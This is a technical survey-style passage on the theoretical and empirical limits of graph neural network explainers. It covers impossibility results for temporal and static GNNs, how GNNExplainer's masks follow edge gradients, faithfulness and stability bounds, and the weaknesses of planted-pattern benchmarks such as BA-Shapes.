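Theorem 3 lets the explainer change features up to $K$ and delete edges in any combination, but the network is now temporal. On the same line of three nodes, node 1 has to output the highest value that node 3 has had so far.

One way to do this is for node 3 to send its current value at each time step and for node 1 to store the highest value it has received. Call this the memory-at-1 model. In the memory-at-3 model, node 3 keeps the record and sends the highest value so far, which node 1 outputs without storing anything. Suppose node 3 has the value 8 in the first time step and 3 in the second:

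| | Memory-at-1 model | Memory-at-3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Output in step 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Stored after step 1 | 8 at node 1 | 8 at node 3 |
| First message from node 3 in step 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Output in step 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Output in either step with a link deleted | 0 | 0 |

Changing node 3's values changes both outputs in the same way, and changing the other nodes' values changes neither. Deleting an edge does not distinguish the models either, because the deletion lasts through all the time steps. Node 1 then never receives anything from node 3, whichever node would have stored it. Vu and Thai point out that removing an edge at only some time steps could distinguish the models. Reading the stored values could too, since they are (8, 0, 0) in one model and (0, 0, 8) in the other.

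The published memory-at-3 model contains two fixable mistakes. Its table of constants closes node 3's sending gate and blocks its memory, but for the accompanying text to be right, both must be open and node 1's memory must be blocked. The message formula also averages in layer 1 when it should take the maximum, because the terms for the difference between the new and stored values start at zero. Node 3 would therefore send 4 instead of 8 in the first step. Starting those terms at the actual difference fixes this.

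The theorem also applies to explainers made for temporal GNNs. *An Explainer for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2022) perturbs randomly chosen nodes, records which predictions change, and fits Bayesian networks that may differ from one period to another. These diagrams can show that the important nodes change over time, but not where the network stores its memory, because the perturbation data are the same for both models.

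### Two memories for the same traffic forecast

Vu and Thai looked for the same ambiguity in networks with trained parts. In their synthetic test, each node of a six-node ring has to report the highest signal seen so far at the opposite node. They obtained two temporal GNNs that each ran over two time steps and always gave identical outputs. The first carried information between steps through the source node, while the second used the whole graph.

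They then repeated the construction with traffic data from Shenzhen and Los Angeles, where the task is to predict traffic speeds from past measurements. For each city they produced two networks with identical forecasts but different stored values. The networks differed in how many nodes took part in the memory and in the range and meaning of the values. An explainer given only the forecasts could not have identified which sensors' nodes were holding information about the past.

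The traffic pairs are more realistic than hand-set gates of 0 and 10, but Vu and Thai assembled each pair from separately trained layers, choosing combinations whose outputs would match. They conclude that unidentifiable cases can result from training, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that such cases can be built from trained layers. It does not test whether training a whole network tends to produce one. Vu and Thai show the stored values but do not report how accurate the forecasts were. They write in the abstract that failures "can occur frequently", but their evidence comes from one synthetic task and two cities, each with a pair built for the purpose, so it cannot show how often failures occur.

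### From temporal to ordinary GNNs

Like Theorem 1, Theorem 2 holds for ordinary, static GNNs, because the disagreement about node 3 remains when the stored values are set to zero. Theorem 3 does not carry over to static GNNs, because without memory both of its models send node 3's value through node 2 to node 1 and have the same transparent model.

Neither static result covers an explainer that may both delete edges and change features. Such an explainer can tell the two models apart in each example with one query of the right kind. On the square, deleting the link 2–3 works as well as deleting 1–2, since it cuts node 1 off from node 3's value only in the node-2 model. On the line, raising node 3 from 4 to 9 gives 9 in the two-source model and 7 in the one-source model. This considerably limits how far the theorems apply to static GNNs, since an explainer can use both kinds of change.

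Combined perturbation does not always find the message path in a static GNN. In one two-layer network, every node sends its feature to its neighbours in layer 1, and the recipients hold the sum through layer 2. In a second network, the nodes hold their features through layer 1 and send them in layer 2. The two networks give the same outputs on every graph, for all features and after any deletions, because deleting a link removes its copies in both layers. Each network uses the same weights at every node and needs no bound $K$. Vu and Thai's framework does not count this pair as a failure, because the transparent model has one variable per node and so does not record the layer in which a message travelled. But someone who wants the path through the computation graph cannot determine it from these outputs.

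An explainer can also fail when the evidence it needs is available. In another experiment on a six-node ring, this time without memory, a signal had to travel two steps, so the correct explanation was two edges. A naive method that ranked edges by how sensitive the prediction was to them found exactly those two. GNNExplainer, allowed to perturb nodes and edges, found half of the correct edges on average and wrongly included a quarter of the others. Picking two edges at random from the four within two steps of the target would give the same score on average. The naive method's success shows that the information was available, so GNNExplainer's errors here came from its search.

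Vu and Thai extend their results to widely used architectures, including GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. They suggest that the gates could come from a zero weight and a constant bias, but with shared weights this would give every node the same gate. Each node therefore needs a fixed feature that marks its role, as on the square. This requirement doesn't weaken Theorem 2, because its explainers never change features. Theorem 3, like Theorem 1, holds only if the explainer leaves the role features unchanged.

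### What deletion does in GCN and GAT

"Deleting an edge" can mean two things. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish structural deletion, which takes the edge out of the graph and recalculates everything that depends on it, from message suppression, which keeps the graph and sets the edge's message to zero. They prove that the two coincide when nodes add up their messages with fixed coefficients, as in the networks in Vu and Thai's proofs and in GIN, a standard architecture. In nine tests with GIN, the two agreed to within 0.00001.

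Suppressing an edge's messages and removing the edge can give different results in GCN, which scales messages by the number of neighbours, and in GATv2, which weights neighbours by attention. In both, removing an edge changes the coefficients of the remaining edges. Suppose the line's models divide each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' neighbour counts. Node 2 has two neighbours and node 1 has one, so node 2's value of 7 reaches node 1 as 7/√2, or about 4.95. Suppressing the messages on the link 2–3 leaves this unchanged, but removing the link leaves node 2 with one neighbour, and the output rises to 7.

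This happens in both models, so the explainer still cannot distinguish them. In the one-source model, structural deletion would give the link 2–3 a sizeable effect even though nothing from node 3 ever reaches node 1. The effect is real, since the link influences the scaling, but it would be a mistake to read it as a message from node 3.

### How common the bad cases are

The theorems prove that every explainer of a given kind fails on some network, but they do not establish how often a practitioner will meet such a network. Other impossibility results have a similar gap. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a broad class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, even for moderately rich classes of model, but this result also concerns what can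 happen rather than how often it does.

Some evidence suggests that ambiguity is common in trained networks. Besides its XOR example, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trains many small networks on logic tasks and counts the valid explanations of each. In one approach, the researchers looked for a part of the network that reproduced its behaviour, then for a logical reading of that part. No network had exactly one such explanation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. However, these networks were not GNNs. The researchers also counted explanations of a single network with its internals in full view, whereas Vu and Thai compare two networks that an outsider cannot tell apart.

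Studies of equally accurate models provide weaker support. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied sources of randomness in training, such as data shuffling and dropout, and found that models with indistinguishable test performance were not interchangeable. But two models can be right equally often while disagreeing about individual cases. If their explanations differ, this may be because their outputs differ, which an explainer could detect. Even different explanations for the same prediction do not prove that the models reached it by different internal routes, because the models may respond differently to the explainer's perturbations.

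Symmetry is also a poor proxy for how often a prediction depends on only one of two routes without the scores showing it. Xu and colleagues found that 93.4% of the molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset have some symmetry, so arrangements like the square, with two interchangeable routes, are plentiful. But equal scores for the two routes are correct in a symmetric molecule, and the square's failure requires features that break the symmetry. The 93.4% therefore measures how often ties occur.

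A direct estimate would require training many GNNs on the same task, finding pairs whose outputs agree under every perturbation an explainer might use, and comparing their recorded messages. Until someone does this, the theorems are best read as a limit on what an explanation can prove, not as evidence that most explanations are wrong.

### Whether identical outputs need separate explanations

One could also argue that the explainers do not fail. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, requires attribution methods to give identical attributions to two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. The paper's justification is that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, regardless of how the network is implemented. By that standard, an explainer is right to treat the node-2 and node-4 models alike.

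The strength of this defence depends on the pair of models. It does not cover the line, because the two-source and one-source models give different outputs whenever node 3 exceeds node 2. On the square, it holds if only the features count as inputs, because node 1's output is the same function of them in both models. If edges count too, deleting one shows that the functions differ, which matters in a road network where links can close. The defence fits the traffic pairs best, because their outputs were identical under all the perturbations considered.

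Changing an input and rerunning the model is a convincing test when the goal is prediction. A traffic manager who wants to know whether a lower reading at one sensor would change the forecast can lower the reading and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach. They found that once the task is concrete, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many elaborate attribution methods. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also allows that several explanations may coexist without harm if each one works for prediction or control.

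Repairing a model, however, requires knowing where it stores a value, and no explanation based on outputs can supply that. Suppose the 8 in the memory example was a sensor fault and an engineer wants to erase it before the second time step. Clearing node 3's stored value lowers the next output to the correct value, 3, in the memory-at-3 model but leaves it at 8 in the memory-at-1 model. An auditor who has to certify which parts of a system retain past data needs the same information about where values are stored.

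*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about language models. It argues that models with identical performance can differ arbitrarily in their internal mechanisms, and that the resulting instability affects whatever people do with the explanations, such as steering or editing a model. It proposes fixing the concepts and the attribution baseline before training, so that every training run shares them and explanations can be compared across runs. The paper does not test this on GNNs.

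Much of the disagreement disappears when researchers state what an explanation is about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists typical errors in the field, including measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. An explainer that changes features measures which inputs matter, so it is an error to present its answer as the route the information took.

### Weakened edges and gradients

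The theorems do not quite cover GNNExplainer, because its soft mask can partly weaken an edge, while the theorems only allow edges to be deleted entirely. Intermediate weights might reveal differences that deletion hides. Recent papers overlook this. *NICE* (2026) lists GNNExplainer with black-box methods that perturb the input and query the model, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) says that GNNExplainer relies on random perturbations, although Ying and colleagues use gradient descent.

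Multiplying every message on a link by that link's weight shows what a soft mask can reveal. For the link between nodes 1 and 2, call the weight $w_{12}$, and name the others in the same way:

| Pair of models | Output of one | Output of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Square, node 3 at 5 | node-2 model: $5\,w_{12}w_{23}$ | node-4 model: $5\,w_{14}w_{34}$ |
| Line, values 7 and 4 | two-source: $7\,w_{12}$ | one-source: $7\,w_{12}$ |
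| Memory as published, $w_{12}=1$, $w_{23}=0.5$ | memory-at-1: 4 | memory-at-3: 1.5 |

Soft masks separate the models on the square, as deletion does, but on the line they give no more information than deletion. In the two-source model, node 3's value arrives as $4\,w_{12}w_{23}$, which cannot exceed $7\,w_{12}$ when the weights lie between 0 and 1. The two models also have the same edge gradients, 7 for the link 1–2 and 0 for the link 2–3. Theorem 2 therefore extends to soft edge masks and edge gradients. GNNExplainer can get around the theorem only by using its second mask, which replaces features and might make node 3's value the larger one.

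The two memory models, however, respond differently when the link 2–3 is weakened. In Vu and Thai's construction, node 3 sends its value to node 2, receives it back in layer 2 and stores what returns, so a weakened link reduces the value twice before storage. At half strength, the 8 from the first time step shrinks to 2 in node 3's memory. In the second step, node 3 sends its new value, 3, which arrives at node 1 as 1.5, whereas the memory-at-1 model still outputs the 4 it received in the first step. The gradient for the link at full strength also differs between the models. It is 8 in the memory-at-1 model and 24 in the memory-at-3 model.

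The proof of Theorem 3 therefore does not cover GNNExplainer's soft mask, but a small change to the construction would make it do so. If node 3 stores its own highest value without sending it to node 2 and back, it sends 8 in the second step, and node 1 receives 4. Both models then output $8\,w_{12}w_{23}$ for every setting of the weights, and their gradients are equal.

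## Why explainers often find the right edges

Edge gradients are often a good guide to which edges matter, though they do not always identify the route a message took. In 2025, He and colleagues proved that under certain conditions GNNExplainer's mask follows the signs of these gradients. This helps explain why the method often succeeds and why it makes some characteristic mistakes.

### Four neighbours and one layer

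Suppose node T has four neighbours, P, Q, R and S, and a GNN with one linear layer adds up their messages to get T's score. The messages are 3, 1, 0 and −2, so the score is 2. If the probability of "positive" is σ(score), the network labels T positive with probability 0.88. GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, which changes the score to

$$z = 3\omega_P + \omega_Q + 0\,\omega_R - 2\omega_S$$

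The four coefficients are the edge gradients. GNNExplainer's cross-entropy term, $-\log\sigma(z)$, falls as $z$ rises, so the best mask keeps P and Q and drops S, which gives a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98. He et al. prove the general case in Proposition 4.1. For a GNN with one linear layer, the mutual information is greatest when the subgraph consists of the neighbours that contribute positively to the predicted class.

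| Neighbour | Edge gradient | Mask explaining "positive" | Mask explaining "negative" | Difference between the masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

R and S both get a weight of 0 in the mask for "positive", although R is irrelevant and S is evidence against the label. S gets 0 because it lowers the score, while R has no effect on the score and gets 0 because of the size penalty. If someone were refused a loan because of a GNN's prediction, GNNExplainer would show the connections that supported the refusal but not the ones that counted in the applicant's favour.

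With two classes, researchers can find the edges that count against a label by running GNNExplainer again with the opposite label as its target and subtracting the second mask from the first. A test by He and colleagues used a graph of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network had to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with masks that kept every edge with a clearly positive gradient. The difference between the masks for the two labels had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. When green was added as a third class, the gradients no longer marked the other colours as negative, because the network could learn separate positive evidence for each class.

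The mask also loses the sizes of the contributions. P contributes three times as much as Q, but both get a weight of 1. This did little harm in the colour task, where every red neighbour counts the same. He et al. suggest that this loss may be why plain edge gradients outperform GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

The size penalty can even remove a neighbour that supports the prediction. If P's message were 8 instead of 3, P alone would bring the probability of the predicted class close to 1. Adding Q would then lower the cross-entropy by only 0.0002, while the usual size penalty would add 0.005, so the objective would be lower without Q.

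### When the sign stays the same

In deeper networks, an edge's gradient can change as its weight changes. Proposition 4.2 covers the cases where the gradient's sign stays the same. If the gradient for an edge is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, with the other edges held fixed, the mutual information is greatest at a weight of 1. If the gradient is always negative, the mutual information is greatest at 0. This follows because the probability of the predicted class rises with the score, so an edge that always raises the score should have as much weight as possible.

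This would explain GNNExplainer's success on artificial graphs with planted patterns. An edge in a planted house pattern probably raises the score for "house" at any weight, so gradient descent moves its weight steadily towards 1. The entropy penalty speeds this up. It has no effect at one half, the average starting weight, but once a weight moves away from there, the penalty pushes it further in the same direction.

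A two-node graph is enough to break the condition. Let A have the value 3 and B the value −2, and use the same two-layer update as in the three-node line. If the link has weight $a$, A's score is

$$z = 3 - 4a + 3a^2$$

and the gradient is $-4 + 6a$. At full weight the gradient is 2, which suggests that the link supports a positive score. Yet deleting the link raises the score from 2 to 3. GNNExplainer moves the weight to 0 if it starts at one half, where the gradient is −1, but to 1 if it starts well above two thirds. The explanation then depends on the random starting weight. This may be part of the reason why Di Mauro and colleagues, who ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph in graph-classification tasks, found that the runs often disagreed.

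He and colleagues measured how often the gradient's sign stays constant. They trained GCN, GAT and GIN networks with one to five layers on five node-classification datasets and three graph-classification datasets, then lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. In node classification, only a small percentage of gradients changed sign, with slightly more changes in more nonlinear networks. In graph classification, almost all gradients changed sign. The paper's remark that the condition holds "surprisingly often in practice" therefore applies only to node classification.

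GNNExplainer's masks nevertheless resembled the positive-gradient masks in graph classification too. He and colleagues suggest that the penalties, which favour weights of 0 or 1, may lead GNNExplainer to keep edges whose gradients are positive at full weight. This explanation cannot hold for every edge, because it fails for the two-node graph when the weight starts at one half.

The similarity scores also need a baseline. In a task where a four-layer network predicted a node's distance from the nearest infected node, GNNExplainer's masks had a similarity of 0.85 with the positive-gradient masks, but if half the edges have positive gradients, a mask that keeps every edge scores 0.71.

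The proofs assume that nodes add up their messages. When nodes average them instead, the sign of an edge's gradient can depend on whether the mask weights enter the normalisation. Suppose a node's two neighbours send 1 and 5, and both mask weights are 1. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that PyTorch Geometric, a standard software library, multiplies each message by its mask weight after normalisation. The average is then $(\omega_1 + 5\omega_2)/2$, and the gradient for the first edge is 0.5. If the weights also enter the normalisation, the average is $(\omega_1 + 5\omega_2)/(\omega_1+\omega_2)$ and the gradient is −1, because strengthening the link to the lower value pulls the average down.

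An edge's effect can also depend on other edges, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may miss this. In the three-node line A–B–C with node values 0, −1 and 4, A's score is 2 with both edges, −2 with A–B alone and 0 without A–B. A–B supports the label "positive" when B–C is present and opposes it when B–C is absent, so its effect has no single sign. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) had already criticised explainers that score edges independently for ignoring such dependence.

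### Upper bounds on unfaithfulness

A different approach is to ask how badly an explanation can misrepresent a model. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, derived the first theoretical bounds of this kind for GNNs. They take a node $u$ and a set $K$ containing $u$ and slightly altered copies of it, with noise added to the features or a few edges rewired. For each one, they compare the network's output on the full graph with its output on the explained part alone. The average difference is the explanation's unfaithfulness, and Theorem 1 limits it:

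$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u' \in K} \left\|f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'}))\right\|_2 \;\le\; \gamma\,\frac{1+|K|}{|K|}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

Here $f$ is the network, $G_{u'}$ is the graph around $u'$, and $t$ removes everything that the explanation $E_u$ omits. $\Delta$ measures how much the omission changes the information that reaches the node. $\gamma$ is the product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices and the Lipschitz constants of its nonlinear functions. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. The bound is low when the explanation omits little or when the network reacts weakly to what is missing.

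For node T, $\Delta$ is the sum of the omitted messages, and $\gamma$ is 1/4, the Lipschitz constant of σ. With many copies that barely differ from T, the fraction in front of $\|\Delta\|_2$ is close to 1:

| Neighbours kept | Probability of "positive" | Unfaithfulness | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| P, Q, S | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| P, Q | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| P, S | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

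An explanation's unfaithfulness cannot exceed its upper bound, but a high bound does not mean that the explanation is unfaithful. For example, keeping P and S gives a lower bound than keeping P and Q, but a less faithful explanation. A bound of zero does not make an explanation useful either, since keeping every edge achieves it.

The table also shows that GNNExplainer's objective conflicts with this measure of faithfulness. GNNExplainer chooses P and Q, which makes the network more confident than it was on the full graph. Keeping S as well would reproduce the original probability exactly. An explainer that collects only supporting evidence can therefore score worse on faithfulness than one that also includes evidence against the label.

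The bounds were somewhat informative in practice. On a graph of 1,000 customers of a German bank, Agarwal and colleagues found no violations of the bounds, and ranking nine methods by their bounds gave a similar order to ranking them by measured unfaithfulness (a rank correlation of 0.72).

However, the proof for explanations made of node features contains an error. It assumes that the lengths of several vectors add up to no more than the length of their sum, but they add up to at least that length. For example, the sizes of 1 and −1 add up to 2, but their sum is 0. The error is negligible for tiny noise, but the experiments used larger noise, with a standard deviation of 1 on about a tenth of the features. Adding the average size of the noise to $\|\Delta\|_2$ repairs the bound.

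### Stability

Agarwal and colleagues also derived bounds on instability, which is the distance between the explanations for a node and for a slightly altered copy. They chose one method from each of three families:

- **Plain gradients.** The bound is the change in the node's features multiplied by the sizes of the weight matrices and of the network's prediction error.
- **GraphMask**, which learns which edges it can drop in each layer. The bound is proportional to the change in the states of the two nodes that an edge joins.
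- **GraphLIME**, which fits a simple model to the predictions for neighbouring nodes. The bound depends on how similar the nodes' features and predictions are to one another, and on how much the noise changes the similarities between features.

They derived no stability bound for GNNExplainer, but its measured instability on the German credit graph was 0.377, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen edges. A small change to a customer's data therefore altered GNNExplainer's explanation about as much as choosing new edges at random would have. Stability alone doesn't make an explainer good, because one that reported the same edges for every input would be perfectly stable.

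Some newer methods optimize for stability directly. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) includes it in the objective, alongside fidelity and interpretability. The method estimates stability by also explaining $N$ altered copies of the graph, so each explanation takes $N+1$ runs.

### Comparison with random edges

Agarwal and colleagues kept the top 25% of edges or features from each explainer and compared the results with random choices. The table gives the unfaithfulness scores on four datasets, where lower is better. PGExplainer trains one small network to score edges and then applies it to new graphs.

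| Dataset | Random edges | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.074 | 0.034 |
| Recidivism | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| Credit defaulter | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.338 | 0.586 |

GNNExplainer scored about the same as random edges on all four. The paper states that random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most datasets, but its tables show this only for Recidivism and MUTAG.

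The structure of the data may explain why random edges did so well. The German credit graph links customers with similar applications and has more than 22 edges per customer. The test used GraphSAGE, which commonly averages the messages from a node's neighbours. If it did so here, a random quarter of a customer's many similar neighbours would have nearly the same average as all of them, and the prediction would barely change whichever edges the explanation kept. When an explainer only matches random edges on such a graph, the reason could be that no small set of edges matters much, rather than that the explainer missed the important ones.

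*Measuring What Matters*, a newer comparison, also uses a random baseline. It removed edges in the order each explainer ranked them and counted how often this lowered the output more than a random order did. Several widely used methods did badly on this test, even though they gave similar explanations each time they were run on the same input. No explainer was best on every measure. A test based on edge order puts GNNExplainer at a disadvantage because its mask loses the sizes of the contributions. In the four-neighbour example, a gradient ranking places P before Q, but GNNExplainer gives them almost equal weights, so their order is close to random.

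### When a class has several patterns

In *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024) identified a further limit, which applies to $r$-local explainers. An explainer is $r$-local if its decision to include a node depends only on the graph within $r$ steps of that node. PGExplainer is local in this sense because it scores each edge from the final states of the two nodes that the edge joins, and in a GNN with $\ell$ layers those states contain information only from nodes within $\ell$ steps.

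Suppose a network calls a molecule mutagenic if it contains an NO₂ group, an NH₂ group or both. When both are present, one group is enough to explain the label. But if the groups are far apart, a local explainer has the same information about the NO₂ group whether or not the molecule contains NH₂, so it cannot leave out one group on the grounds that it has already reported the other.

Theorem 2 turns this into a formal limit. It assumes that the patterns occur independently, lie more than $r$ steps apart and sit in an otherwise random graph. It also assumes that the explanation has, on average, no more edges than the largest pattern. Huang and colleagues argue that, under these conditions, no $r$-local explainer is optimal once the objective gives enough weight to predicting the right label.

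The published proof of this part is only an outline and does not cover every case. If there are two patterns of five edges, each present with probability 0.6, reporting every pattern present takes 2 × 0.6 × 5 = 6 edges on average. This exceeds the limit of 5, so a local explainer must sometimes omit necessary edges. If the probability is 0.4, the average is only 4, and the argument from size no longer rules out a local explainer.

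Huang and colleagues combine several local explainers to overcome the limit. Each explainer scores the edges, and another small network uses information about the whole graph to weight each set of scores. They tested the method on 1,000 artificial graphs with two patterns per class, measuring how much of a single pattern appeared among the top-ranked edges. This coverage was 0.433 for PGExplainer and 0.712 for a combination of three explainers. The chance that a pattern edge outranked an ordinary edge rose only from 0.755 to 0.789, so most of the improvement was at the top of the ranking.

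Locality does not explain GNNExplainer's coverage of just 0.114, because GNNExplainer adjusts all the edge weights together to fit the prediction for the whole graph. The weights it gives one pattern can therefore depend on another pattern far away.

Whether an explainer should report only one pattern depends on what the explanation is for. One group is enough for someone who wants the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction. But a chemist who wants to alter the molecule until the network no longer classifies it as mutagenic has to change both groups, so an explanation that highlights both would be more useful.

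## Tests against a known answer

Much of the evidence that explainers find the right edges comes from datasets in which researchers planted the answer. In the usual test, as Tortorella (2025) describes it, researchers choose or generate graphs with a marked explanation, train a GNN on them, run the explainers on the trained network, and compare the results with the marked explanation. The test is objective and takes few resources, but a mismatch can mean either that the explainer was wrong about the network or that the network never used the marked part.

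### Houses in a random graph

BA-Shapes, the best-known of these datasets, comes from Ying and colleagues' paper on GNNExplainer. Its base is a random graph of 300 nodes, grown so that new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. The base has 80 "houses" attached to it, each with five nodes and six edges that form a square with a triangular roof. The GNN has to classify every node as the top, middle or base of a house, or as not part of a house. For any node in a house, the expected explanation is the whole house.

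Explainers usually give each edge a score, so researchers measure agreement by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the planted pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The early results were impressive. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), who introduced PGExplainer in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, reported these AUC scores:

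| Dataset | Planted pattern | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | house | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| BA-Community | house, in one of two linked communities | 0.836 | 0.945 |
| Tree-Cycles | six-node ring | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| Tree-Grid | 3×3 grid | 0.875 | 0.907 |
| BA-2motifs | house or five-node ring | 0.742 | 0.926 |

PGExplainer came out ahead on all five. Later comparisons did not reproduce so clear an order.

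### How results change with the network

The early tests used one kind of GNN at a time. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa and colleagues ran ten explainers on eight architectures and six datasets. They measured plausibility as the AUC against the planted answer, and fidelity by how the prediction changed when the network received only the explanation or everything except it. The conditions favoured the explainers because the researchers excluded networks that could not learn the task, explained only examples the network had classified correctly, and ranked each pairing of network and explainer by the class it explained best.

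Even so, the results depended heavily on the architecture:

| Task | Measure | Easiest to explain on average | Hardest to explain on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify whole graphs | Plausibility | GCN | GIN |
| Classify whole graphs | Fidelity | GCN | GIN |
| Classify nodes | Plausibility | GraphSAGE | Cheb |
| Classify nodes | Fidelity | GIN | GraphSAGE |

GIN was the hardest network to explain for graph classification, but its explanations had the highest fidelity for node classification. GraphSAGE's explanations for nodes matched the planted answers most closely but reproduced its predictions worst, so a test that used only planted answers would have made it look like the best-explained network.

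Longa and colleagues could not account for most of these differences. However, their GCN and Set2Set networks had the same message-passing layers and differed only in how they pooled the nodes' final states into a prediction for the whole graph. GCN was easier to explain, which suggests that pooling alone can affect how well explainers perform.

The order of the explainers changed too. For whole graphs, a plain edge gradient had the highest plausibility overall, which fits He and colleagues' analysis of why gradients carry so much useful information. For nodes, GNNExplainer was the best on average and PGExplainer did very poorly, which reversed the original ranking. On one dataset, PGExplainer's scores for different edges were so close together that the researchers discarded them. Yet with GCN on BA-Shapes, PGExplainer reached a plausibility of about 0.9 for the tops and bases of houses,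 but only about 0.5 for the middles. A benchmark score therefore applies only to the combination of explainer, network, dataset and class that was tested.

### The six-node ring

Vu and Thai's ring experiment without memory is a planted-pattern test in which the correct answer follows from the network's depth. The ring has six nodes, numbered 1 to 6 in order. For example, if node 3 is active and the network must pass its signal to node 1, the signal has to go through node 2, because the network has two layers and the signal can take only two steps. The correct explanation is therefore edges 2–3 and 1–2, and the other four edges are wrong.

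Vu and Thai compared GNNExplainer with the naive edge-deletion baseline:

| Method | Correct edges found | Wrong edges included | Correct nodes found | Wrong nodes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive edge deletion | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GNNExplainer, changing node features | 100% | 50% | 61% | 39% |
| GNNExplainer, changing features and edges | 50% | 25% | 58% | 42% |

When GNNExplainer could change only node features, it found both correct edges every time but also selected two of the four wrong ones. The extra edges were probably 1–6 and 5–6, the mirror image of the true route. In this task the features of nodes 2 and 6 carry no signal of their own, so changing them does not help distinguish between node 1's two neighbours.

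Vu and Thai present this as support for their first theorem. It shows the same kind of error, but the ring is an easier case than the square, which has two equally short routes. On the ring, once an explainer has found that node 3 matters, the route can be worked out from the graph and the fact that the network has two layers. The theorem does not rule out a correct answer here, but GNNExplainer did not infer the route.

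No theorem explains the result with both kinds of change. Vu and Thai's third theorem covers such explainers, but it depends on the network having memory, which the ring network lacks. The baseline's perfect score shows that edge deletions alone supplied enough evidence, so GNNExplainer's errors came from how it searched or how it turned the mask into an answer.

The explainer's scores for nodes, like its scores for edges, are close to guesswork. Someone who picked at random three of the five nodes within two steps of node 1 would find 60% of the correct nodes and include 40% of the wrong ones. The explainer also used the additional kinds of perturbation badly, finding fewer of the correct edges than it did with features alone.

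### When the network did not use the planted answer

An accurate network has only one possible route on the ring, but most planted patterns give it much more choice. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that the standard test can fail because the GNN does not use the edges that the designers marked. An explainer that correctly reports what the network used then gets a lower score.

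The house shows how. Suppose the base graph is a tree, which contains no loops, and the task is to decide whether a graph includes a house. A network can get every answer right by looking for the triangular roof and ignoring the walls. A faithful explainer would give the three roof edges a score of 1 and everything else 0. Half of the six house edges then outrank all the other edges and half tie with them, so the AUC is

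$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

A program that always highlighted the whole house, without ever consulting the network, would score 1.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports a case of this problem, in which a square or a triangle predicted the label as well as the complete house did. The grid dataset that Longa and colleagues used has the same weakness. They note that the smallest subgraph that separates the two classes is a single square, because the random base contains no squares, while the marked answer is the full 3×3 grid with 12 edges. A faithful explanation of a network that relies on one square would have an AUC of only about 0.67.

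A graph can also contain several complete patterns, each of which is enough for the label. Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* warns that the marked answer may include only one of these patterns, while the trained network relies on another.

Other planted answers are too easy to find. In a Tree-Cycles graph, if a ring node is at least two steps from the point where the ring joins the tree, every edge within two steps of it belongs to the ring. An explainer for a two-layer network therefore cannot choose a wrong edge for that node. A method that ranked edges only by their distance from the target would do well on these nodes without any information about the network. High scores on such easy patterns are weak evidence that an explainer can identify what a model relies on.

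Weak training causes the opposite problem. If a network has not learned to recognise houses, the house is not the reason for its predictions, and even a perfect explainer will not return it. Longa and colleagues therefore set a target of 95% training accuracy. GraphSAGE and GAT missed it on three of the four graph-classification datasets, so the researchers left those networks out. Without this check, the networks' failures would have counted against the explainers.

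Even an accurate network may not look for a planted pattern in every class, because it can learn to recognise one class and treat the other as the default. Faber and colleagues trace one version of this to the bias term, a constant that the network adds whatever the input is. If the constant alone favours "no house", no edge explains that label. Longa and colleagues call this behaviour laziness and found signs of it in a dataset where graphs in one class contain either a house or a grid and graphs in the other contain both. For graphs with both, explanations that matched the planted answer also tended to reproduce the prediction. For graphs with only one, the explanations with high fidelity included parts of the random base, and those that picked out the house or grid did not reproduce the prediction.

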